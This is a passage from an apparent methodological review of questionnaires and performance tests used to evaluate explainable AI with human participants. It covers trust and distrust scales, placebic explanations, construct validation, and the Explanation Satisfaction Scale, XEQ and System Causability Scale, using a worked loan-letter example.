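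It would have been better to combine the first five constructs into one score for overall preference and to report cognitive load separately. The study gives no fit indices and doesn't compare its six-factor model with a simpler one, so it isn't certain that a two-score version would fit well. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their* (2026) made such a comparison for an 11-item scale of trust in AI. Treating benevolence and integrity as separate factors barely changed the fit (CFI was .957 instead of .955), and the two correlated at .966, so the researchers merged them.

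### Trust and distrust

The opposite problem arises when a questionnaire intended to give one score appears to measure two things. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a 12-item scale for trust in automated systems in 2000, and it has become the most widely used questionnaire for trust in AI. Seven items are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative. Trust and distrust correlated at about −.95 in the original research, so the developers treated them as opposite ends of one dimension. Later researchers have sometimes reverse-scored the negative items to produce a single score and sometimes reported separate scores for trust and distrust.

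*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, which produced 2,970 sets of ratings. The AI behaved well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot gave absurd answers, for example that 50 is larger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

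| | One factor | Two factors | Standard used in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (df) | 2857 (54) | 1257 (53) | p above .05 |
| RMSEA | .157 | .103 | below .06 |
| SRMR | .085 | .051 | .08 or lower |
| CFI | .887 | .952 | .95 or higher |

A two-factor model clearly fits better than a one-factor model, although its RMSEA is still far above the standard cutoff. Alpha was .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items. Scharowski and colleagues strongly recommend reporting separate averages for trust and distrust, and never reversing the distrust items to form a single score.

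Average trust and distrust scores correlated −.70, or about −.77 after correction for unreliability. Based on the published loadings, the square root of the AVE is .85 for trust and .77 for distrust, so distrust is at the limit of the Fornell–Larcker criterion. But pooling good and bad AI behaviour strengthens the correlation, because the failures both lowered trust and raised distrust. Whether the AI behaved well accounted for 45% of the variance in trust and 41% in distrust. Without that difference, the correlation would be only about −.47, so people who had seen the same kind of behaviour often differed in trust without a matching difference in distrust.

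#### A second attitude or an effect of wording?

There are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, point out that someone might trust a language model to write an email but distrust it to write code. Someone who has never used the system might have little trust and little distrust. On a single scale, that person could get the same score as someone who has had bad experiences with it. The trust and distrust items also differ in content, since a system can be undependable without being deceptive.

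Every distrust item is also negatively worded, and wording alone can create a second factor. The best evidence comes from an experiment on a different questionnaire, an 18-item scale for how much people enjoy thinking. Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, randomly assigned 1,266 students to four versions of it. In the original version, which has nine positive and nine reversed items, one factor fitted poorly (CFI .70), two factors based on wording fitted much better (.91), and the two correlated only .56. The second factor almost disappeared when all the items were worded in the same direction. The same two groups of items correlated .98 when the researchers rewrote the reversed items to be positive, and .99 when they made every item reversed by using opposites.

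Carelessness is one cause. Scharowski and Perrig cite a simulation in which a scale's factor structure was distorted when only 10% of respondents overlooked the reversal. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) studied 1,112 Turkish students, 11% of whom failed an attention check, and found that all six reversed items on a 36-item scale were among the ten most affected by careless answers. But carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the trust scale's results, because Scharowski and colleagues had already removed people who failed their checks.

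Careful people can also give answers that look inconsistent. Someone with no strong view may mildly agree with both "dependable" and "deceptive", and others may not see two supposed opposites as contradictory. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* describes a familiar sequence in which developers reverse some items of a one-dimensional scale, find two factors, and start a debate about whether the scale measures two concepts. The same question arose with the System Usability Scale, and two usability researchers recommended keeping one score because the theory gave no reason to separate positive from negative items.

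Scharowski and colleagues also offer evidence from emotions, but it is compatible with trust and distrust being either separate attitudes or opposite ends of one. Positive feelings correlated .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. They argue that if distrust were just the reverse of trust, the correlations in each pair should differ only in sign. But a general habit of choosing high or low numbers would also make them differ in size. If a single attitude correlated .29 with positive feelings and the habit added .12 to each correlation, the results would be .29 + .12 = .41 for trust and −.29 + .12 = −.17 for distrust. For negative feelings, a correlation of −.39 and a habit effect of .07 would give −.39 + .07 = −.32 for trust and .39 + .07 = .46 for distrust.

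A better test would separate content from wording by using items such as "The AI is honest", a positive item about deception, and "The AI is unreliable", a negative item about dependability. With several items of each kind, researchers could see whether answers group by topic or by positive and negative wording. Adding a wording factor to the existing model is a poor substitute, since *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* reports that such models do not remove the effect of wording from individuals' scores.

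Reporting trust and distrust separately is sensible for now because two scores preserve more information than one. It is still unclear whether they are separate attitudes, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a strong reason not to infer that they are from factor analysis alone.

### One score, several or both

Researchers should choose their scores before they look at which explanation did better. Otherwise they could pick whichever version favours their own method. The choice should depend on how distinct the factors are and on how much of the total score reflects something common to all the items, which omega hierarchical measures:

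| Finding | What to report |
|---|---|
| One factor fits about as well as several, or the factors correlate close to 1 | One score, named after what all the items share |
| The factors are clearly distinct, and the general factor accounts for only a modest share of the total | Separate scores and no total |
| The factors are distinct, but the general factor accounts for most of the total | The total as the main result, with the separate scores beside it |
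| The factors follow the direction of the wording | Separate scores, without claiming that they are separate attitudes |

Two factors can reasonably be called "clearly distinct" if the whole confidence interval for their correlation lies below .85. In the loan study, the correlation is .33, with an interval of roughly .18 to .48, and the general factor accounts for only 44% of the variation in the total. The team should therefore report clarity and usefulness separately and drop the overall averages of 3.9 and 3.5. Explanation A's overall advantage of 0.4 points could come from an advantage of 0.8 points on clarity and none on usefulness.

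## Comparing ratings with understanding and performance

Factor analysis can show the loan team that its eight items measure two things, but not that those things are clarity and usefulness. Four items that all reflected how much people like the bank would also form a factor. To rule out such alternatives, the team has to compare its scores with something other than the items.

### Stating predictions in advance

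*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a score when there is no accepted standard to check it against. Researchers write down what their theory implies about the construct, including which other measures the score should and should not correlate with and which groups should score higher. Cronbach and Meehl call this web of expected relations a nomological network. The researchers then collect data and check whether the score fits these predictions.

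Their example is a test of proneness to anxiety. Scores should correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. But ambitious students might sweat too, so the researchers also check whether scores correlate with career aims or social class. If they find almost no correlation, they can fairly safely reject the idea that the test measures ambition.

A prediction can fail because the score does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the theory, but only if they test the revision on new data. They also warn that a statistically significant result does not settle whether a test "is valid", because the aim is to estimate how far the score reflects the construct. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have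 followed their advice to quantify this.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that every score reflects both the construct being measured and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may correlate because they measure the same attitude, or because each person was in the same mood when filling in both. To separate these influences, researchers need to measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods.

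In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The test scores had a reliability of just .28, so the second correlation could hardly have exceeded .48, but .13 is still far below that. The ratings seem to have reflected classmates' general opinion of each child much more than the child's courtesy.

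### Designing the tests for the loan study

A known-groups test compares cases that should differ on the construct. The loan team could add an explanation that has the form of a reason but contains no information: "We compared your application carefully with our lending criteria. Our system refused it because it did not meet them." It should be about as long and as polite as explanation A, so that people don't rate it lower just for being shorter or ruder.

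This letter should score low on usefulness but not on clarity, because it is easy to follow. To test the clarity score, the team needs a different bad letter, such as explanation A rewritten in banking jargon. The jargon would probably lower usefulness too, because people can't use an explanation they don't understand. With 100 people per letter and a standard deviation of 1.0, the team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points.

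Passing a known-groups test is only modest evidence that a rating scale is valid. A score that separates a good letter from an empty one may still not distinguish between two decent letters. A general liking for explanation A could also raise both scores.

A convergent test compares the score with another measure of the same construct, preferably one that uses a different method. Participants could describe in their own words what it was like to read the letter, and two assistants who haven't seen the ratings could code each comment for clarity and usefulness. The comments are still about how the explanation seemed, but people write them without agree-disagree statements to guide them. These are some invented results:

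| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clarity rating and clarity in comments | .45 |
| Usefulness rating and usefulness in comments | .40 |
| Clarity rating and usefulness rating | .29 |
| Clarity and usefulness in comments | .25 |
| Rating of one quality and comments on the other | .15 |

By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the top two correlations should be clearly above zero and higher than the .15 in the bottom row. Ideally, they should also exceed the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method (.29 and .25), a standard that Campbell and Fiske say measures often fail. These results meet all three criteria. If the clarity rating had correlated .29 with the usefulness rating but only .20 with clarity in the comments, the way people fill in questionnaires would have more influence on the scores than clarity does.

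A criterion test compares the score with an outcome that people care about for its own sake. The usefulness items are about whether the explanation would help people decide what to do next, so the team could test how well people make that decision. Participants would choose among four changes the applicant could make before reapplying, only one of which would lead the bank's model to approve the loan. The team can identify that change by running the model. Guessing would produce 25% correct answers, and 100 people per letter would give the team a good chance of detecting a rise to 45%.

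Choosing the right change resembles counterfactual simulation, which *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, by Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, describes as a task where people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. The team could use both tasks, but people should give their ratings before they find out how well they did, since their result could change their opinion of the letter.

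The team can analyse a criterion test in two ways, which may give conflicting results. It can check whether people who rate a letter as more useful make better decisions, or whether the letter with the higher average rating leads to better decisions. Confident, financially experienced people might rate every letter highly and also choose well, so higher ratings would correlate with better decisions across people even if the letters were equally helpful. The bank needs the second comparison to choose between letters.

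### Placebic explanations

The idea of an empty explanation comes from an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues. A researcher asked people at a library copier if she or he could go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if they were told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if they were told only that the researcher had to make copies. Langer's team called this last kind of information placebic, after the placebo in medicine.

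In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty Germans with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

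The group that saw placebic explanations gave a median answer of 4 out of 5 to all eight questions about trust and understanding. The group that saw real explanations also had a median of 4 on six of the questions, and 5 on the other two. The group that saw no explanations had medians of 3 or 4 on the five trust questions. With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues report only descriptive results.

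The explanations also seem to have affected choices. The app recommended a salad for lunch although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. However, even the placebic text promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. Several people mentioned this when explaining their choice, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

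Eiband and colleagues recommend placebic explanations as a baseline for future studies. If researchers compare a new explanation only with no explanation, they can't tell whether people are responding to its content or just to having received an explanation.

People do not accept every poor explanation, though. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-classification study, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none. An explanation that people can see is bad may do more harm than one that is just uninformative.

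In 2020 Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* that people could prefer and trust one decision-support interface even when they performed worse with it than with an alternative, according to Schuff and colleagues' summary. Such ratings would lead a developer to choose the worse interface, which is a more serious problem than ratings that are uninformative because they fail to distinguish two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also found that tests of people's mental models were a poor guide to how well they would work with the AI. A bank that wants applicants to make better decisions should therefore test those decisions, not only whether applicants can predict the model.

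### Teaching chess and pension decisions

Joe Shymanski, Jacob Brue and Sandip Sen compared placebic and useful explanations in two experiments. In both, an AI agent taught people a skill, and the researchers wrote its explanations by hand.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* describes an experiment with chess puzzles about forks (attacking two pieces at once) and pins (attacking a piece that shields another). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did up to ten practice puzzles, and when they made a wrong move, an agent recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got a placebic explanation, for example that the move was the most advantageous. A third got the recommendation with a useful explanation, for example that the pawn now forked the king and rook. Everyone then tried five test puzzles without help and rated nine statements on a seven-point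 scale.

Ratings from the 96 people who completed the survey did not differ significantly between the three groups for satisfaction with the practice (p = .50), satisfaction with the agent (p = .85) or the perceived power of the explanations to teach (p = .21). The researchers had expected any explanation to be more satisfying than none. They suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

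On the test puzzles, scores combined speed with the number of moves. The group with useful explanations averaged .129, the group with placebic explanations .102, and the group without explanations .110. Only the difference between the useful and placebic groups was significant (p = .024).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers dropped unfinished, very slow or error-filled attempts, which left 208 of 371 attempts and 70 of 97 people. The explanations may have affected who finished, so the remaining groups may not be comparable. The analysis also appears to treat the 208 attempts as independent. If two attempts by the same person correlated .3, the p-value would rise to about .10. With 29 to 35 people per group, the survey had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, so it can't show that people found the explanations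 equally satisfying.

Their later experiment is stronger. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited 189 people in the United States through Prolific and split them equally into the same three groups. Participants chose the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age and how far off they had been.

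For a person who should wait until 70 to file, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The useful explanation was that the person would live long, so filing later would increase their monthly payments. In ten test cases without help, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. They did significantly better than the placebic group (p = .0025). They also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than the group without explanations (p = .036), but the difference in years between those two groups was not significant (p = .073).

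The ratings separated the useful and placebic explanations less well:

| Measure | Advantage of useful over placebic explanations (standard deviations) | Correlation with a person's test error |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.60 | – |
| Perceived explanatory power | 0.30 | −.32 |
| Satisfaction with the practice | 0.23 | −.39 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.04 | −.07 |

The figure for test accuracy is a calculation from the published averages and test statistic.

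Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction with the agent. They also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any difference large enough to matter, which they set at half a point on the seven-point scale. The result only just passed (p = .048), so a true difference of 0.4 points would still be compatible with the data.

They conclude that satisfaction ratings can't replace tests of performance. That is right for satisfaction with the agent, but two of the three items on that scale were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and someone can enjoy a friendly agent that teaches them nothing. The result was inconclusive for the items on explanatory power, which were about whether the explanations helped. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.65 standard deviations, so these ratings may have distinguished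 between the explanations hardly at all or about as well as the test did.

The correlations with test error are also hard to interpret, because participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and gave their ratings afterwards. People who knew they had done well had good reason to agree that the practice had prepared them. Shymanski and colleagues describe another experiment in which people's ratings of their own understanding fell after they took a test. The correlations might have been weaker if participants had rated the explanations before the test.

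### Felt and actual predictability

In their second experiment with their perceived-predictability scale, Schuff and colleagues separately measured how predictable people felt a system was and how well they could predict it. The system judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative by adding up a score for each word, and it made systematic mistakes, such as classing "Wasn't good..." as positive. The 200 participants studied 20 examples, predicted how the system would classify new sentences, and then filled in the scale.

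Six groups of 25 people saw a heatmap that coloured the important words, a bar chart of each word's importance, or no explanation. In each of these three conditions, one group could also try their own sentences. Two further groups of 25 saw no explanations and used systems that added a medium or large amount of random noise to the word scores.

| What differed | Perceived predictability | Correct predictions |
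|---|---|---|
| Format of the explanation | Changed (p = .03) | No significant change (p = .24) |
| Random noise | No significant change (p = .67) | Fell (p < .01) |

People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the system than people who saw bar charts, although both formats gave the same information. Schuff and colleagues can't tell whether the heatmaps increased this feeling or the bar charts reduced it. The groups were also small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of format on correct predictions.

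The noise result is a failed prediction in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, because people should feel less able to predict a more random system. One possible explanation is that the scale doesn't measure felt predictability, although it did distinguish consistent from erratic systems in the earlier experiment with coloured shapes. Another is that the theory is wrong to assume people notice randomness. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, which they could not do with meaningless shapes. The experiment may also have made the randomness too hard to see, since only two of the example sentences appeared more than once. Repeating more sentences would help test this.

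Across all 200 people, perceived predictability correlated only .05 with correct predictions (95% confidence interval −.09 to .19). Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that the scale predicts correctness, based on a model that allows for curved relationships and adjusts for trust, noise and several other factors. In that model, people with higher perceived predictability made somewhat more correct predictions, and people with higher trust made fewer. The weak correlation and the model's result may both be right, because the model in effect compares people who trust the system equally. But a researcher can learn very little about how well someone predicts the system from their perceived-predictability score alone.

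People who rated the system as more predictable also tended to trust it more, with a correlation of .56 between the two ratings. Yet heatmaps made the system feel more predictable than bar charts did while lowering trust. Two ratings that correlate across people can therefore still move in opposite directions when the explanation format changes.

### Explainability, trust and accuracy

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. Their 286 participants on Mechanical Turk answered 14 multiple-choice questions that required common sense, such as what a fictional person would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was right on nine of them. When it was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer. Participants then filled in a 30-item questionnaire on how explainable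 the agent was, and others on trust and the agent's social qualities.

Perceived explainability correlated .56 with trust, .43 with the agent's perceived social competence, and .15 with the number of correct answers on a 14-question test. It shared about 31% of its variance with trust and 2% with accuracy. A test that short is fairly unreliable, but even if its reliability was only .50, correcting for random error would raise the correlation with accuracy to no more than about .22.

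Silva and colleagues argue that the correlation with trust supports their questionnaire, because it shares no questions with the trust questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske's objection still applies, though. The same people answered agree-disagree statements about the same agent in the same sitting, so some of the correlation probably comes from the shared method. Accuracy was the only one of these measures that did not depend on participants' opinions.

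Silva and colleagues also conclude that explainability improves performance. The correlation can't show this, because people who found the questions easy may have both answered more of them correctly and found the explanations easier to follow. Comparing the eight randomly assigned groups provides a better test. Explainability scores differed significantly between the groups, but accuracy and trust did not.

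People who had seen no explanations gave an average explainability score of 158 out of 210, or 5.3 per item on a seven-point scale, even though many items asked about "the explanations". People who had seen the probability of each answer averaged 145. Only counterfactual explanations, at 177, scored significantly higher than no explanation. People without explanations may have been rating the agent's suggestions or their overall impression of the agent.

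Including wrong suggestions was a good design choice, because if an AI system is always right, an explanation that makes people follow it blindly will look helpful. When the system is sometimes wrong, researchers can see whether an explanation helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

### Is felt understanding worth measuring?

Critics of ratings argue that explanations are supposed to have a practical effect. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025) objects that ratings of confidence or understanding measure only users' opinions, and calls for measures based on observable behavior. The Social Security experiment supports this view, since satisfaction with the agent did not reflect a real difference in what people learned. Developers also have an incentive to improve whatever they measure, so if they measure only satisfaction, they may produce explanations that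 are pleasant to read but leave people just as likely to make mistakes.

Schuff and colleagues defend the other position with a comparison from education. In a study of university teaching, students learned more in active classes than in lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress. A researcher would have needed to measure learning to identify the better method, and students' feeling of learning to understand why they might resist it.

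People act on how well they feel they understand an explanation. An applicant who finds a refusal letter baffling may never contest it, even if they would have passed a test on its contents. Someone who wrongly feels that they understand the letter may stop asking questions. Ratings are needed to measure these feelings, and tests are needed to check whether they are justified. Computed metrics cannot replace ratings either, as the weak results for counterfactual explanations showed.

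Performance measures need validating too. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that different measures can give opposite results. An explanation that slows people down but prevents mistakes would look bad if researchers measured time and good if they counted errors. A task can also be too easy or too unlike the real decision. If the loan study's test asked only which factors the letter mentioned, people could pass it by remembering words they didn't understand.

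Most of the disagreement goes away once researchers specify what they want to claim:

| Claim about explanation A | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People find it clearer than explanation B. | Clarity ratings |
| People are more satisfied with it. | Satisfaction ratings |
| People feel better able to decide what to do next. | Usefulness ratings |
| People understand why the bank refused the loan. | A comprehension test |
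| People can predict the model's other decisions. | A prediction task with new cases |
| People make better choices about reapplying. | A decision task with a known best answer |
| People rely on the model only when it is right. | Decisions on cases where it is right and cases where it is wrong |
| It reflects how the model reached its decision. | Tests on the model itself |

Ratings are enough for the first three claims, provided the scores have passed known-groups and convergent tests. For the next four, ratings can help explain a result but can't replace the task. For the last, neither ratings nor tasks are enough, since people can find an unfaithful explanation convincing and still perform well with it.

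The loan team should decide which claim matters most before it collects data. People might rate explanation A as more useful, even though 45% of those who read explanation B choose the right change and only 30% of those who read explanation A do. If the letter is meant to help applicants reapply successfully, the bank should prefer explanation B and use the clarity ratings and comments to find out what people disliked about it. It could then present the same information in a more readable form and run both tests again.

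## Choosing among the published questionnaires

The loan team wrote its own eight items, but a published questionnaire would have saved it work and made its results easier to compare with other studies' results. Few XAI researchers use one. Among 73 user studies, *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* found only 19 that used an evaluation framework shared with another study in the review. One reason may be that researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that the field has several definitions of the same properties and no agreed framework.

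Four questionnaires are the most obvious candidates for collecting ratings from people who receive explanations. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, has eight items. Wijekoon and colleagues developed the XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) Scale for interactions that include several explanations. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller published the System Causability Scale in 2020, modelled on a popular usability questionnaire. Attanasio and Mortezapour translated the System Causability Scale in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025). The newest are the TechTra scales, which Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach designed for technology of any kind in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (2026). TechTra-P measures how transparent a product seems, and TechTra-N measures how much transparency people want.

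| | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | XEQ | System Causability Scale (Italian) | TechTra-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Construct** | Feeling of understanding the system | How far an interaction meets a person's need for explanations | Usefulness of explanations and usability of their interface | How transparent a product seems |
| **Items** | 8 (7 in the 2023 article) | 18 | 9 of the original 10 | 10 |
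| **Validation sample** | 35 expert raters, 8 volunteers | 13 experts, 238 participants | 15 experts, 5 students | 191, 23 and 73 participants |
| **Reliability** | Alpha .86, but unclear whose answers | Alpha .96; retest correlation .76 (35 people) | Not tested | Alpha .87 and .91 |
| **Factor structure** | Not tested | One dominant component; no fit indices | Not tested | One component; no confirmatory analysis |
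| **Outside evidence** | Good and bad explanations | Good and bad interactions | None | Related questionnaires; explanation and no explanation |

The development of the perceived-predictability scale by Schuff and colleagues is better documented than that of most of these questionnaires, but the scale measures how predictable a system feels, not how good people find its explanations. The 30-item questionnaire by Silva and colleagues is about an agent that makes suggestions.

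### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues took seven qualities from the psychological literature, including understandability, completeness and usefulness, and wrote nine items. At a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, they asked 35 people whether each item was essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Many found the only reversed item, which was about irrelevant details, confusing. Dropping it left eight items.

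The content validity ratio normally counts only "essential" votes, but Hoffman and colleagues also counted "useful". If raters picked among the three answers at random, two-thirds of their votes would count on average, which gives a ratio of (2/3 − 1/2) / (1/2) = .33. The reported averages for different groups of raters are between .43 and .60. Hoffman and colleagues cite a threshold of .50 and accept the lower values because the sample was fairly large. With 35 raters, a ratio based on "essential" votes alone would need to reach only .31 to rule out chance. When "useful" counts too, the equivalent threshold is about .66, which is higher than any of the reported averages.

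The three figures given for the scale's internal consistency can't all be right. They are an alpha of .86, an average correlation between items of .71, and correlations of .41 to .76 between individual items and the total. Eight items with an average correlation of .71 would have an alpha of about .95, and a typical item would correlate more than .80 with the total. The .71 is probably the mistake, because an alpha of .86 implies an average correlation of .43, which fits the item-total correlations well.

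It is also unclear whose answers these figures describe. They appear directly after the results from the 35 raters at the meeting. If they come from those raters, they show only that people who thought one item essential tended to think the same of the others, not that users rate explanations consistently. Only eight volunteers rated explanations, and an alpha of .86 from eight people has a 95% confidence interval of about .64 to .97.

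The volunteers were students and junior researchers at the first author's institute. They rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works and how computers predict hurricanes. Experts wrote the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and errors. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, and Hoffman and colleagues report F(1, 6) = .455 with p below .08.

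The reported F of .455 seems to have a misplaced decimal point. If four people rated good explanations and four rated bad ones, the published averages and standard deviations (3.40 and 11.46) give an F of 4.55. The p-value is then .077, rather than the .53 or so that an F of .455 would give. The average of 42.75 is impossible for eight five-point items, which can add up to no more than 40. Nine items can add up to 45, so the volunteers probably filled in the version that still contained the confusing item.

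With these corrections, the difference between good and bad explanations is 12.75 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 27.4), so the effect could be very large or zero. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but the only known-groups test compared two groups of four people and probably did not use the final scale.

In their 2023 revision, Hoffman and colleagues leave out the alpha, the content validity ratios and the good-versus-bad test without correcting any of these figures, and they describe their own studies as small in scale. They also list only seven items, omitting the one about when to trust the system, although trustworthiness is still among the qualities the scale is meant to cover. The first item now begins "From the explanation, I know" instead of "I understand". They give no reason for either change. Because the versions differ, readers have to check which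 one a study used.

Later studies provide better evidence. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* had people rate explanations using the eight items on a five-point scale, and reported an alpha of .91. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, a study of AI diagnosis with 80 participants, found that people who received explanations of individual decisions gave higher ratings of satisfaction, sufficiency, usefulness and completeness. People who received only a general explanation of the AI gave ratings no higher than those who received none.

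The scale can therefore detect a difference between explanations, but it may not measure the feeling of understanding the system, as it is meant to. Most of the items mention how the system works, so a general explanation should raise the ratings. The study's interpretation is that people were reacting to the immediate situation.

### The XEQ Scale

Wijekoon and colleagues designed XEQ for cases such as a conversation in which someone questions a chatbot about a decision. They collected 33 items from the System Causability Scale and from three questionnaires by Hoffman and colleagues, then wrote seven more about interaction. Merging similar items left 32. They invited 38 XAI experts to rate these for relevance; 13 did, and 18 items remained afterward.

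The experts' agreement was moderate. The average content validity index was .88, just below the standard of .90 that the researchers cite, and all 13 experts agreed on only four items. The researchers also kept four items that only ten experts considered relevant. One of these, "The experience provided answers to all of my explanation needs", is close to the definition of the construct and later had the highest correlation with the total score.

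In XEQ's validation study, 238 people saw a good or bad version of either a chatbot that recommended university courses or a website that handled welfare applications. The bad versions gave less varied explanations that did not fit the user's questions or level of knowledge. Although XEQ is meant for interactive explanations, participants did not use the systems themselves. They watched a recorded interaction and imagined themselves as the user.

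The alpha of .956 implies an average correlation of .55 between items, which agrees with the published factor loadings. Wijekoon and colleagues tested stability by having 35 people rate the chatbot again four weeks later. They report a correlation of .756 between the two sittings and an intraclass correlation of .861, which they describe as strong consistency. The second figure is the reliability of the average of two sittings, which the Spearman–Brown formula derives from the first as 2 × .756 / (1 + .756) = .861. Someone who uses XEQ once should expect a reliability over time of about .76, with a 95% confidence interval of .57 to .87. This may be slightly high, because the sample combined people who had seen the good chatbot with people who had seen the bad one.

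People who saw a good version averaged 71 points out of 90, and those who saw a bad version averaged 58. Wijekoon and colleagues describe this as a difference of 1.76 standard deviations, but their other results point to a much smaller one:

| Result | Expected if the difference is 1.76 | Expected if it is 0.82 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value of the t-test | About 10⁻³¹ | About 10⁻⁹ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁹ |
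| People correctly classified as having seen the good or bad version | 81% | 66% | 63% |

The expected percentages come from placing people above or below a single cutoff on the total score. A difference of about 0.8 standard deviations is still good evidence that the scale responds to quality, although the researchers made the bad versions worse in several ways at once. The average answer for a bad version was 3.2 out of 5, slightly above neutral.

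For the chatbot study, the researchers recruited 68 people at their institute and 70 through Prolific. The good chatbot also had 68 participants and the bad one 70. The researchers state that assignment was random, so the matching numbers may be a coincidence. But if each chatbot was rated by people from a different source, the difference between the chatbots' ratings could partly reflect who rated them.

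The evidence for four separate dimensions (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement) is weak. Wijekoon and colleagues assigned the items to dimensions by consensus and then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, but they report no fit indices or correlations between the factors. They defend the four-factor model on the grounds that every loading exceeds .5. However, eight of the 18 loadings are above 1, which is unusual for standardised loadings when each item has only one factor. The loadings are probably unstandardised, in which case the .5 standard does not apply. The scree plot and the high alpha both support using a single score.

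This matters because they recommend using the four scores to decide what to improve. In their example, a manager at an insurance company sees a low utility score from the sales staff and adds another explanation method. If the four scores mostly measure the same overall impression, a low utility score does not show that utility is the problem. The manager would learn more by asking the staff what went wrong.

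Wijekoon and colleagues did not compare XEQ with any other measure, because they knew of no earlier scale for the same construct and had already borrowed items from the closest one. They could have compared it with coded comments or with a test of how well people understood the chatbot's recommendations.

### The System Causability Scale

The ten items of the System Causability Scale cover topics such as whether the explanations were consistent, whether they arrived promptly and whether the user could change the level of detail. According to Wijekoon and colleagues, the scale has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

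Researchers have nevertheless treated the scale's reliability as established. In *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, a 2022 study of a tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer, 11 pathologists filled in the scale after three reviewers had discussed the questions and reached a consensus. The researchers describe this consensus as high inter-observer reliability, but agreement among reviewers about the wording is not evidence that the pathologists' answers are reliable.

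Attanasio and Mortezapour were careful in the early stages of translating the scale into Italian. Two bilingual experts translated it independently, the researchers reconciled their versions, and a third person translated the result back into English without seeing the original. The scale's main developer then checked the back-translation. Fifteen experts rated the Italian items, and five students thought aloud while answering them.

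The researchers dropped the item about whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, because the experts' ratings gave it a content validity ratio of .08, below the minimum of .49. This seems sensible, since respondents can only guess how quickly other people would learn.

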